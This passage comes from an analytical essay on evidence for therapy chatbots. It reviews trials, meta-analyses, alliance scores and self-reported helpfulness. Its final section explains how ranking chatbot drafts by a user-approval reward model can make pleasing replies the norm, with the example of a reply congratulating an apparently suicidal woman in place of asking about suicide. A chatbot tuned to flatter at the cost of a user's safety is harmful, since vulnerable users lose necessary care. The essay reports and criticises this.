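A trial that compares a chatbot with a waiting list cannot isolate the benefit of replies that fit the particular user, which is the only part of the benefit that concerns competence as distinct from warmth. Several other things can contribute to the difference between the groups. A daily prompt reminds people to take stock of how they feel, which may help a little whatever the chatbot then writes. Users expect a new treatment to work, while people on a waiting list know they have received nothing, and some may put off other steps because their turn is coming. A user who practises testing a belief against evidence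 might get the same exercise from a workbook. Warm replies may help even if they would suit anybody equally well. In Therabot's case, the difference also includes whatever the supervising staff contributed.

Heinz and colleagues tried to give both groups equal contact with the researchers where possible. This removes one difference in attention, but the Therabot group still had prompts and hundreds of messages that the other group did not. The researchers suggested three reasons for Therabot's success: its basis in established therapies, its availability at any hour, and the natural, personal conversation a generative model allows. All three are plausible, but the trial can't show which mattered most.

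A written course can produce a large difference from a waiting list even when nobody replies to the participants. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, tested a nine-week written course on 263 adults with social anxiety. Some received weekly written feedback on their exercises from a psychologist, a student therapist or a language model, while 44 took the same course alone. At the end, the average symptom score, on a scale from 0 to 68, was 26.2 with feedback, 24.4 without it and 40.0 on the waiting list. Across all treated groups, the effect compared with the waiting list was d = 1.23, well above any of Therabot's.

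The comparison between feedback and no feedback is unreliable because only 20 of the 44 people who worked alone completed the final questionnaire, and the data are compatible with a modest advantage for either version. The comparison with the waiting list is much more reliable. Social anxiety is a different problem from depression, so we cannot conclude that a good workbook would have matched Therabot. But an effect of 0.8 compared with a waiting list does not show that the conversation caused the improvement.

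### Chatbots compared with other chatbots

Comparing a therapy chatbot with a different chatbot is a better way to learn what it adds. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, did this with 147 English-speaking adults, none of whom were in psychiatric treatment. One group used ChatMind, a generative chatbot that follows solution-focused brief therapy. In each session it asks about the user's problem and hopes, then guides the user towards a small step that might help. A second group used ordinary ChatGPT, which ran mostly on GPT-4o at the time. Kuta and colleagues told this group to talk to it about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot. Both groups were to have nine sessions over three weeks, while a third group received nothing.

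Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind (d = 0.47) and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT (d = 0.44) than in the third group. The 0.19-point difference between the two chatbots was not significant (d = 0.03). Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale that also covers daily functioning. Kuta and colleagues note that even the PHQ-9 improvements were smaller than the change of about 3.3 points that patients are commonly thought to notice.

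The trial was too small to show that the therapeutic design contributed nothing. The confidence interval for the difference between the chatbots runs from 0.46 in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's. The trial could reliably detect an advantage for ChatMind over ChatGPT only if it was about 0.6 or more, which is larger than ChatMind's advantage over no treatment. If therapeutic skill adds 0.2 to the effect of a friendly chatbot, a trial of this precision would detect the difference only about 15% of the time. By Bayes' rule, someone who thought it 50% likely that skill adds this much should still think it about 47% likely after the trial failed to detect a difference.

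Only 92 of the 147 participants completed the final questionnaire. In the ChatMind group, 39% completed all their sessions, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group, perhaps because ChatMind required a promotional code and had a more rigid format. Among participants who followed the protocol, the ChatGPT group had slightly better results for depression.

A trial that tests whether therapeutic skill matters also needs a control chatbot that lacks it, and ChatGPT has some. Its training text presumably included a great deal about therapy, and a user who tells it about a quarrel with her sister may well get a sensible question or a standard CBT exercise in return. A tie between ChatMind and ChatGPT could therefore mean that skill makes no difference, or that both chatbots have about the same amount of it.

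ELIZA meets that requirement better than any modern system. Two trials, by Gaffney and colleagues (2014) and Bird and colleagues (2018), compared it with MYLO, a program that asks questions meant to help users see a problem from a new angle. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a meta-analysis from October 2026, pooled two comparisons of MYLO with a conversational control and found no reliable advantage for depression. The confidence interval, from −0.580 to 0.911, is wide enough to include a large difference in either direction. In both ELIZA trials, however, participants rated MYLO as more helpful.

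*Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (So, Sekizawa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial to vary a program's replies. The trial randomly assigned 1,187 adults in Japan to one of two versions of an online CBT course or to a waiting list. Each week, participants in both course groups watched a 15-minute video and filled in a thought record, a form for recording a situation, the thoughts it prompted and how they felt. In one version, software analysed the entries and gave advice, for example when somebody had entered a feeling where a thought belonged, and an animated character responded with sympathetic messages and matching facial expressions. In the other version, the character kept a neutral face and made noises such as "Uh-huh", similar to ELIZA's "Please go on". Both groups were told only that their course used the latest technology,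 so neither knew which version it had.

After seven weeks, the average PHQ-9 score was 7.90 with the responsive version, 7.75 with the neutral one and 8.28 on the waiting list. None of these differences was significant, and the results were similar three months later. By the sixth week, a little over 40% of people using the responsive version were still doing the exercise, compared with about 30% of those using the neutral one. Satisfaction was the same in both groups.

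This null result is more informative than the tie between ChatMind and ChatGPT because each group had nearly 400 people. The width of the published intervals suggests that the responsive version's average advantage was probably not much more than half a point. But this estimate covers everyone who was offered the course, and only about half of them did the first week's exercise. Most participants also had mild symptoms, which left little room for improvement. The trial's ethical approval dates from 2015, so the software was much less capable than a current language model.

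So and colleagues suggest that the sympathetic messages kept people going. Participants who received one in the first week had about ten times the odds of continuing, while the advice had no significant effect. The messages were not assigned at random, however, so they may not have caused the difference. Someone who skipped the first exercise presumably gave the software nothing to respond to, and people who skip the first exercise tend to skip later ones.

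Because these trials all used the PHQ-9, it is possible to compare their results in points:

| Comparison | Time | Extra fall in depression score |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot and waiting list | 4 weeks | 3.5 |
| ChatMind and no treatment | 3 weeks | 2.7 |
| ChatGPT and no treatment | 3 weeks | 2.5 |
| Responsive CBT course and waiting list | 7 weeks | 0.4 |
| ChatMind and ChatGPT | 3 weeks | 0.2 |
| Responsive and neutral CBT course | 7 weeks | −0.1 |

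The participants differed too much for an exact ranking, and Therabot's users had more serious problems. But the two comparisons between active programs gave the smallest differences, as one would expect if most of the benefit came from things both programs supplied.

### Expectation

Expectation is probably the least visible of those things. Hlynsson and colleagues cite an example from drug treatment, in which doctors gave patients with social anxiety the antidepressant escitalopram but told them it was an active placebo, a pill that causes side effects without treating the illness. Their response rate was less than a third of the rate among patients who knew they were taking escitalopram.

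Participants' expectations can easily affect the results of a chatbot trial. Participants know whether they have the chatbot, many volunteered because they like the idea, and they score their own symptoms. Hope can make people feel better, but it can also make them report milder symptoms when they feel the same. Participants in Kuta and colleagues' trial had a very favourable view of AI therapy at the start, and those with the most favourable view were the most likely to complete the final questionnaire.

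Researchers can separate belief from treatment by varying both. In the trial of feedback for social anxiety, half of the people who received AI-written feedback heard that a human had written it, and half of those with human feedback heard that it came from an AI. This makes four groups:

| | Told human | Told AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | true | false |
| AI feedback | false | true |

Comparing the columns gives the effect of the belief, and comparing the rows gives the effect of the actual source. Before treatment, 74% of people rated the course as more credible when they imagined a human giving the feedback. By the end of treatment, however, neither the belief nor the actual source had made a detectable difference to their symptoms. People told that the feedback came from an AI scored 0.73 points lower on the 68-point scale than those told it came from a human (confidence interval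 5.52 lower to 4.06 higher).

This null result is weaker evidence about expectation than it seems. The deception only partly worked. On a scale from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human), participants told that their feedback was human gave an average rating of 46.5, and the others 26.5, so even the first group was unsure on average. The trial also stopped early, with 263 participants instead of the planned 480. Most importantly, it varied beliefs about who wrote the feedback, but everyone in the four groups knew that they were getting a real treatment, so the hope of getting better may have been equally strong in all of them.

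A trial could directly test how much expectation contributes to a chatbot's benefit by describing the same chatbot to half of its users as a proven treatment and to the other half as a writing aid with unknown effects. Giving both groups the same neutral description, as the Japanese researchers did, is simpler and equalises expectations at the start, but it cannot measure how much they contribute.

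Expectations that start out equal across a trial's groups may not stay equal. If a chatbot's first question addresses someone's main problem, that person will probably expect more from the second session. Part of the expectation effect would then result from the chatbot's skill, and a researcher who statistically removed the whole effect would underestimate what skill contributes. Asking about expectations before and after the first session would help to separate the expectations people arrived with from those the chatbot's skill produced.

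### Pooled results

Single trials are small, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses. The most recent one on generative chatbots, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026, covers 20 trials. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises it. On average, the chatbots reduced depression by g = 0.21 compared with the control groups. This amounts to 1.2 points on the PHQ-9 if individual scores have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, roughly the figure in the ChatMind trial.

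The interval around that average runs from 0.02 to 0.41, so it only just excludes zero. The usual method treats the variation between trials as known exactly, but researchers have to estimate it from a handful of results. A stricter method, the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman adjustment, allows for that uncertainty and gives an interval from −0.04 to 0.46. The average effect is therefore probably positive, but it could be zero.

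Other reviews report higher averages, usually with wide confidence intervals. Zhang (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, pooled 14 trials of generative chatbots. Du, Ren and colleagues, in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, analysed the two kinds of chatbot separately. Four of that review's five authors work for a technology company in Beijing. *Effectiveness of AI-Driven Conversational Agents in Improving Mental Health Among Young People* (2025) covers people aged 12 to 25. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (November 2026) covers chatbots that deliver CBT. In the table, positive numbers mean the chatbot groups improved more than the controls, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

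| Review | Chatbots | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesil's summary | generative | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |
| Zhang | generative | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) | 0.43 (−0.18 to 1.03) |
| Du and colleagues | language-model | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |
| Du and colleagues | rule-based | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
| *Effectiveness of AI-Driven Conversational Agents in Improving Mental Health Among Young People* | all kinds, young users | 0.61 (0.35 to 0.86) | 0.06 (−0.21 to 0.32) |
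| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* | CBT | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |

The reviews agree that chatbots reduce depression a little, but they share many of the same trials, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. None of them finds a significant effect on anxiety, and neither did the first Woebot trial in 2017, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. This may be because anxiety often improves when people face what they fear, and many chatbots may do little to help them do this. The written course for social anxiety included exercises in facing fears and had a large effect. However, Therabot's result for anxiety is an exception to the pattern, so this explanation is only a guess.

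An average also doesn't show how much the trials differ. For all outcomes together, Zhang found an effect of 0.30, with a confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.59. The prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect would lie in a new but similar trial, runs from −0.85 to 1.67, or from serious harm to a very large benefit. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, a review of 11 trials from June 2026, likewise gives a prediction interval for depression from −0.58 to 1.50. Some trials found no benefit, including one in women during pregnancy and after birth that Shroff (2026) reports in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*.

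This variation arises partly because "generative chatbot" covers very different tools. In some of the trials that Zhang pooled, ChatGPT explained anaesthesia to patients before an operation, and in others a chatbot helped nervous students practise English. Zhang found that chatbots built mainly for company and emotional support had an average effect of 0.77, while those built for particular tasks had almost none. This comparison does not test warmth against therapeutic technique, because the tasks included things like preparing for surgery, though supporters of the common-factors view might welcome the result.

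The quality of the trials is also a problem. According to Yesil, 14 of the 20 trials in the November meta-analysis had a high risk of bias and only two had a low one. Some of this is hard to avoid, because people always know whether they are talking to a chatbot or sitting on a waiting list. But researchers can avoid the bias that comes from analysing only the people who completed a program. *Efficacy of AI-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy interventions for anxiety and depressive symptoms*, a systematic review from 2026, found that 4 of 16 AI-delivered CBT programs reduced depression more than the control when researchers analysed everyone they had randomised, and 7 did when the reviewers also counted analyses limited to people who completed the program. People who stay with an app are often the ones it suits, so leaving out the rest makes it look better. Zhang estimated that trials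 with clearly significant results were about three and a half times as likely to enter the meta-analysis as other trials, which suggests that some disappointing results were never published.

The pooled evidence doesn't show that generative chatbots outperform rule-based ones, as they should if fluent, individual replies were an important ingredient. In Du and colleagues' review, the average for language models is higher, but its interval is so wide that it contains the whole interval for rule-based chatbots. The review of CBT chatbots found no difference between generative systems and those that retrieve prepared replies, and all four programs that succeeded in the stricter analysis were rule-based. These comparisons are between different trials with different participants, so they are not conclusive. Yesil reports that generative tools had more engaged users and seemed more empathic than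 rule-based ones, but produced no better alliance than other conversational programs. The Japanese trial similarly found more engagement but no extra relief.

### A trial that would isolate skill

To measure what skill contributes, a trial would need two chatbots that are alike in everything else. Making one of them rude or clumsy would not do, because users would then miss the warmth as well. One workable design keeps both chatbots kind and fluent and varies only whether their help suits the person who gets it:

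1. Both groups use the same app under the same name, with the same introduction, the same reminders and the same procedure for emergencies.
2. The same language model writes the replies for both groups, with identical instructions about tone and length.
3. In the first group, the program reads the conversation and chooses the therapeutic step that suits this user. In the second, it delivers a step that it chose for some other user at the same stage. A man who avoids parties because he is afraid of blushing might receive a kind and well-written exercise for people who lie awake worrying about money.
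4. After the first session, users rate the chatbot's warmth and how much they expect it to help. Experts who don't know which group a conversation came from rate its skill. The trial is a fair test if the groups differ in skill and match in warmth and expectation.
5. At the end, the researchers compare the symptoms of everyone they randomised.

Both groups would receive the same techniques in the same amounts, because every step given to the second group would be one that someone in the first had received. Of the factors that contributed to Therabot's advantage over the waiting list, only the fit of the replies would differ between the groups. If the first group did better, that would be evidence of competence, and also of understanding, since its chatbot's only advantage would be that it responded to the facts about each user.

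Such a trial would have to be large. The number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect is roughly:

n = 16 ÷ d²

To detect an effect of 0.2, a trial needs 400 people per group. If 40% fail to complete the final questionnaire, slightly more than in the ChatMind trial, the researchers should recruit about 670 per group. For an effect of 0.1, they would need 1,600 per group even if nobody dropped out. Recruiting this many people would be expensive in a trial of human therapists but is feasible for an app with millions of users.

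Someone who thinks the relationship is itself the skill could reasonably object that this design may not keep warmth and fit separate for long. After the third exercise about money, the man who is afraid of blushing will probably stop feeling that the chatbot cares about him, however kindly it writes. The fourth step would then show a difference in warmth, and the trial would no longer be comparing two equally warm chatbots. That result would suggest that a good relationship with a chatbot depends on competence, but it would leave open whether the better fit helped directly or only by maintaining the relationship.

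A trial with four groups can deal with part of this objection by varying warmth as well. One chatbot is warm and its steps fit the user, one is warm and they don't, and two neutral chatbots differ in the same way. If each label stands for the average improvement in that group, then:

effect of fit = ½ × [(warm, fitted − warm, unfitted) + (neutral, fitted − neutral, unfitted)]

If fit helps as much when the chatbot is neutral as when it is warm, the benefit of fit doesn't come only from making warmth convincing. If fit helps only when the chatbot is warm, fit and warmth are parts of a single skill, which is roughly the objection.

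No published trial appears to have used either design. The Japanese trial comes closest, since it kept the course, the exercises and the description the same and varied only the responses. But it had just two of the four groups. The responsive version was both warmer and better fitted to what people had written, so if it had reduced symptoms more, nobody could have told which difference was responsible. ChatMind and ChatGPT differed in app, format and therapeutic method, and probably did not differ much in skill. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, 2025) reports a randomised trial that examined safety and users' experience rather than what relieves symptoms. Meta-analyses can't fill the gap, and Zhang excluded any trial in which the control group also had a chatbot, although those trials could be the most informative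 about skill.

Even the four-group trial would not test how well a chatbot handles suicidal messages, the skill that the woman with the cat needed. No ethics committee would let researchers give half of the participants a chatbot that handles these messages badly, so all participants would have the same emergency procedure, and any difference between groups would come from ordinary sessions. Existing trials also exclude many of the people most at risk. The Japanese researchers excluded anyone with severe suicidal thoughts, and Hlynsson and colleagues excluded people with a significant risk of suicide or a recent attempt.

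## Users' reports of alliance and helpfulness

Trials of therapy chatbots usually record what participants thought of the chatbot as well as how their symptoms changed. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* notes that most researchers ask participants only about satisfaction or ease of use. Some have measured the therapeutic alliance, which modestly predicts improvement in human therapy, and several chatbots have scored about as high as human therapists. Defenders of chatbots can cite these scores as direct evidence that software can do the relational part of therapy.

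### Asking whether software likes its users

Researchers usually measure alliance with the short form of the Working Alliance Inventory, which has 12 statements, four each about goals, tasks and the bond. Clients rate each statement from 1 to 5, and the score for each subscale is the average of its four ratings. *CARE* (2026) explains that counsellors can fill in an almost identical version, which gives researchers both parties' accounts of the relationship. Studies of chatbots have only the user's account.

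To adapt the questionnaire, researchers replace "therapist" with the chatbot's name. Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, did this for Woebot. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, did it for another CBT chatbot, whose staff had written its replies in advance. The technology is now out of date, but both papers give the average rating for every statement. Five of them, in shortened wording, are:

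| Statement | Subscale | Woebot | Wysa |
|---|---|---|---|
| We respect each other | bond | 4.20 | 4.40 |
| It likes me | bond | 3.89 | 3.72 |
| We agree on what I should work on | goal | 3.45 | 3.83 |
| We are working on my problem in the right way | task | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| I am clearer about how I might change | task | 2.53 | 2.92 |

Users of both chatbots rated the statement about mutual respect highest of the 12 and the one about clarity on how to change lowest. They had used the chatbots for only a few days, so they may not have had time to become clearer, though respect also takes time to develop, at least between people.

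A human therapist may or may not like a client, and the client can be wrong about it. Woebot's scripts sent the same kind words to everyone who reached the same point in a conversation, so nothing in the program amounted to liking one user more than another. Woebot often reminded users that it was a robot, so they were not deceived. They probably answered a slightly different question, such as whether its manner was friendly. Participants in the first Woebot trial, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, called it "he", "a friend" and a "fun little dude", which are sensible descriptions of a likeable character. But a rating of 4.20 for mutual respect can't mean what it would mean between two people, so it isn't directly comparable with therapists' scores.

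Statements about goals suit software better, but a chatbot can get users' agreement easily. Woebot's users mostly replied by choosing from a list. Xu (2025) reports in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* that anyone who found no suitable option had to keep asking for more or leave the conversation. Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?*, reviewed 28 studies and found no standard definition of an alliance with a chatbot. In two of the studies the chatbot itself set the goals at the start, so users who carried on had agreed to them more or less by default.

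### Who answered, and when

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025), Therabot, the generative chatbot that reduced symptoms compared with a waiting list, had an average alliance score of 3.59. The standard deviation was 1.27, so users' ratings varied a good deal. Two later studies followed newer chatbots for longer. *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026) examined Clare, which people can phone or text. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* (Mostovoy, Pineda and colleagues, 2026) examined Pat, which coached parents between group sessions led by human therapists.

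| Chatbot | Who answered | When | Average alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | 36,070 of 177,212 eligible users | first 5 days | 3.36 |
| Wysa | 1,205 of 67,215 invited users | first 5 days | 3.64 |
| Therabot | participants in the trial | within 4 weeks | 3.59 |
| Clare | 53 of 348 active users | first 5 days | 3.20 |
| Clare | the same 53 | 4 weeks | 3.40 |
| Pat | 54 of 88 parents | 4 weeks | 4.10 |

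The claim that Woebot formed "human-level bonds" rests on its score of 3.84 on the bond subscale. Darcy and colleagues compared this with 4.0 for individual CBT and 3.8 for group CBT. The CBT clients had been in therapy for two to eight weeks, and nobody tested the differences statistically. The group figure came from just 26 people in treatment for tinnitus, a constant ringing in the ears, as did the convention that a bond score of 3.45 or more is high. Everyone who wrote the Woebot study worked for its maker, as did two of the four people who wrote the Wysa study. In both studies the chatbot itself asked the questions, which may have made users more generous, as people might be if they had to tell a therapist to her face whether she seemed to care.

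Only about one in five eligible Woebot users answered. If the others would have given an average bond score below 3.35, the average for all users would have fallen below the threshold for a high score. Those who didn't answer may have liked the app less, since people tend to abandon apps they dislike.

The Clare study suggests that the users who stay can be those who started with a weaker alliance. In an earlier report on the same group of users, the average alliance after a few days was 3.76. At that early stage, the 53 people who were still taking part four weeks later had given an average of 3.20, and the 21 who lasted eight weeks had given 2.91. Some enthusiasts may have got what they wanted from a conversation or two and left, but the data can't show this. Selection can distort an alliance score in either direction, so a published average from people who happened to answer is a poor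 guide to what users in general think.

There is even less evidence about how an alliance develops. Only 226 Wysa users answered again three days later, and the small rise in their scores was not statistically significant, though the paper's summary describes it as an improvement. Pat's average score stayed close to 4.1 for 12 weeks, but 59 of the 88 parents answered only once, so the scores at different times came mostly from different parents. The parents may also have given the chatbot some of the credit due to a good human therapist.

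### What a high score shows

A high alliance score could mean that a real working relationship has formed. It could also mean that the chatbot is pleasant to use, or that users supply most of the relationship themselves, as ELIZA's users seem to have done. These explanations lead to different predictions.

Conversation evidently adds something to alliance scores beyond pleasantness, which a good book can also provide. In one study that Malouin-Lachance and colleagues reviewed, people rated their alliance with a chatbot higher than their alliance with self-help reading by d = 0.83, a large difference. Pleasantness still matters, because alliance scores overlap heavily with satisfaction. Mostovoy and colleagues cite a correlation of .67 between the Working Alliance Inventory and a questionnaire about satisfaction with treatment, so the two share about 45% of their variance. Psychiatric News'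 *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) likewise reports that Therabot's users praised its interface as well as their bond with it.

There is also evidence that the bond users report comes from the users themselves. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, the earlier report on Clare, found that a strong bond formed within three to five days, particularly among the loneliest users. *A bridge, not a destination* suggests that such bonds may be projection, in which people credit a system with qualities it doesn't have. One of Xu's participants felt closer to Wysa because it "shared the exact same experience I had". Wysa has no experiences, and its staff must have written the reply for anyone with a similar problem.

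However, if the bond depended only on the user, the same person should bond with any friendly chatbot. Xu's study can test this because every participant used both Woebot and Wysa, for two weeks each, in random order. Of the 34 students who enrolled, 26 completed the study, and Xu interviewed them every week. Eighteen described at least a light bond with one or both chatbots. By Xu's classification of each participant, 10 of them bonded with only one. Woebot led the conversation, while Wysa mostly let the user lead. Some students wanted to be led, but others felt that Woebot disregarded them when it would not change the subject. The bond depended on the match between the person and the tool, so projection can't be the whole explanation.

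This kind of match is one requirement of a working relationship. Students in Xu's study also lost interest when advice was generic, which suggests that they were responding to more than a friendly tone. But a real working relationship should also help people get better, and the evidence for that is mixed. Malouin-Lachance and colleagues cite a study in which alliance scores for a smartphone app without a therapist predicted continued use and a fall in distress. Among the 53 Clare users, too few to settle the matter, the correlation between alliance and symptoms or loneliness was never stronger than .20, and people who sent more messages reported a weaker alliance. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Belgians who mainly used ChatGPT, also found only a weak connection between alliance and frequency of use.

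The bond is probably the least informative part of the alliance score. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) analysed Reddit posts about using AI for mental health. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), a favourable attitude to the AI was associated at .93 with agreement on tasks and .79 with agreement on goals, but only .12 with the bond. The first two figures are inflated, because a post that praises an AI's help is likely to count as evidence of both agreement and a favourable attitude. The low figure for the bond is harder to explain this way. Some people described a strong bond and regretted it, often because they felt addicted or dependent. Yet Woebot and Wysa scored highest on the bond subscale, and it is the one their researchers compared with human therapy.

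On this evidence, an alliance score mainly measures how well a chatbot's manner suits what a person wants from it. Defenders could reply that the alliance in human therapy also depends largely on the client's perception, and that clients' own ratings predict improvement. That is a fair defense of the scores as evidence of benefit, but a chatbot can suit a person's wishes and still miss what the situation requires.

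### The effect of knowing the source

Judgements of quality also depend on who people think is speaking. Dolan (2026), in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, reports an experiment by Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain in which 84 graduate students of clinical psychology read six therapy transcripts. Three came from sessions with human therapists and three from a customised version of ChatGPT. The students rated the transcripts for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness, in three phases:

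1. With the sources hidden, they rated the AI transcripts higher on all three qualities.
2. With the labels swapped, they preferred the AI's text, which they now thought a human had written.
3. With the true labels, they rated the human transcripts higher on all three.

The most telling result is that the ratings for accuracy also reversed. A label might reasonably change how warm a sentence feels, since sympathy from someone who has suffered differs from sympathy in general, but it cannot make a statement about depression more accurate.

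The experiment is limited because the same students went through the phases in the same order and may have guessed its purpose. They were also training for a profession that AI might threaten, and they were reading other people's conversations, not seeking help. In the trial of feedback for social anxiety, by contrast, telling people that an AI had written their feedback made no detectable difference to their symptoms, so labels may affect people's opinion of help more than its results.

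Woebot's users knew they were rating a machine, so they may have given it lower scores than they would have given a human who said the same things. Therapists may likewise get higher scores because they are human. A difference or a tie between a chatbot's alliance score and a therapist's therefore doesn't show how their conduct compared.

### Feeling helped and being helped

Helpfulness is a simpler measure than alliance, and users of general chatbots often report it. In the Belgian survey, 79% of 276 members of the public called the chatbot helpful for their mental health, and 11% reported negative experiences. Bernaerts and colleagues had recruited them with an open call for people who used AI in this way, which would naturally attract satisfied users. Among 73 psychology students who took part for course credit, only 53% called the chatbot helpful and a third were neutral. The students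 were also younger, and most rarely used chatbots for this purpose, so recruitment may not explain the whole difference.

Even an honest and representative 79% would not show how many people had benefited. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in the 1930s, is a cautionary example. Researchers paired about 500 boys by background and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help. Counsellors visited the chosen boys for an average of five years, befriended them and their families, and arranged tutoring, medical care and summer camps. Joan McCord traced the men 30 years after the programme ended. In *A Thirty-Year Follow-Up of Treatment Effects* (1978), she reported that about two-thirds of the treated men who answered her said the programme had helped them. Some said it had kept them off the streets.

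But the treated men were just as likely as the men in the comparison group to have a criminal record, and those who had committed one crime were more likely to commit another. They also had more signs of alcoholism and serious mental illness, and had died younger. McCord's evidence of harm is open to question, since she compared the groups on many outcomes and some differences could be due to chance. Welsh and colleagues, who followed the men into old age, reported in 2019 that mortality no longer differed. Still, there was no sign of the benefit that most of the treated men believed they had received.

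Their mistake is understandable. A man who remembers a kind counsellor and has stayed out of prison will naturally think the counselling helped, since only McCord could compare him with his untreated counterpart.

Single-session debriefing after trauma is a more direct comparison, and it left some road-accident victims worse off than no treatment. A Cochrane review by Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) found no evidence that a single session prevents post-traumatic stress disorder, and recommended that employers and services stop making it compulsory. In a trial that Small, Lumley and colleagues published in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000, a midwife offered women a conversation about their experience after a caesarean or an assisted birth. Of the women who had the conversation, 94% rated it helpful or very helpful. Six months later, 17% of the women in the debriefing group were depressed,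 compared with 14% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial gave no evidence that the conversation most women found helpful had prevented depression.

The women may still have been right about something, since a conversation can comfort someone on a hospital ward without affecting her depression six months later. That comfort is worth having, but it would be a mistake to treat the women's answer as evidence about depression.

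### Reporting a state and judging care

One reply is that researchers can measure distress only by asking people about it. The PHQ-9, which supplied most of the depression results in the chatbot trials, is itself a self-report, so anyone who dismisses users' testimony would seem to have to dismiss the trials as well.

The childbirth trial shows why this doesn't follow. The women filled in the depression questionnaire themselves, just as they did the helpfulness ratings, but the two supported different conclusions because the questions were different. A person answering "How low have you felt this week?" reports a state, while answering "Did the session help?" requires a judgement about cause and "Was this good care?" a judgement about quality.

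Users are better placed than anyone else to report their own state, although hope or a poor memory can distort their answers. Researchers can investigate what caused a change in that state by comparing the reports of the two groups in a randomised trial. Judging the quality of the help requires knowing what a skilled helper would have done, which most users have no reason to know. The Working Alliance Inventory mixes these kinds of question. Whether users are clearer about how to change is largely a report of their state, while whether the work on their problem is "correct" is a judgement of quality. Woebot and Wysa both had their lowest rating on clarity about how to change, which is awkward for the case in their favour.

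Users also tend to judge quality by a general impression. In the trial of Amanda, a chatbot for relationship problems, participants rated its therapeutic skills on 17 items. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* reports that 16 of these items reflected a single factor, meaning that people who rated Amanda highly on one skill tended to rate it highly on the others. The skills may go together, but more likely people rated those 16 items mostly by how much they liked Amanda.

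Users' opinions of quality still have some value. If a user feels patronised, an expert who disagrees has probably missed something. Users are also good at spotting certain mistakes, because they know the facts of their own lives. Beatty and colleagues found 15 Wysa users who complained that it had misunderstood them or made no sense, and there is little reason to doubt them. Such complaints are good evidence that a tool failed to understand, but their absence is much weaker evidence that it understood, because some users are forgiving, like the one who told Wysa, "Don't worry. I will figure it out by myself and you're amazing!"

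Omissions are harder for a user to notice than mistakes. The woman who found a home for her cat could have accurately told a researcher how she felt that night, that the chatbot was kind and that its reply pleased her. But she could not have marked it down for failing to ask about suicide unless she knew it should have asked. If a company trains its next model on ratings like hers, the training can correct mistakes that users notice, but it will reward a pleasing reply even when the reply leaves out a necessary question.

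## Experiments on what user approval rewards

### From ratings to the next version

Companies learn what users approve of partly from ratings, such as stars or a thumbs-up, and partly from behaviour, such as how long people talk, whether they ask for a different reply and whether they come back the next day. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, give an unusually plain account of what a company can do with this information. The company was Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. The method had five steps:

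1. Chai collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, and recorded what the user did next.
2. Software labelled the replies. Under one scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back. Under others, it counted if the user didn't ask for a replacement, or gave it enough stars.
3. A second, smaller language model, called a reward model, learned to predict the label from the conversation so far.
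4. In live use, the chatbot drafted several replies to each message, and the user saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.
5. Chai gave the new version to some users and the old one to others, and compared how long they talked and how many returned.

Conversations became up to 70% longer, and user retention rose by more than 30%. Chai wanted its chatbots to be entertaining, so this was a success by its own standard.

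The fourth step can turn a rare reply into the usual one. Suppose that when the woman writes about her cat and her papers, 75% of a chatbot's drafts ask whether she is thinking of suicide and 25% congratulate her. If the reward model prefers congratulations, she will get them whenever at least one draft contains them. With four drafts, the number Chai used in some of its tests, the chance of that is:

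1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68

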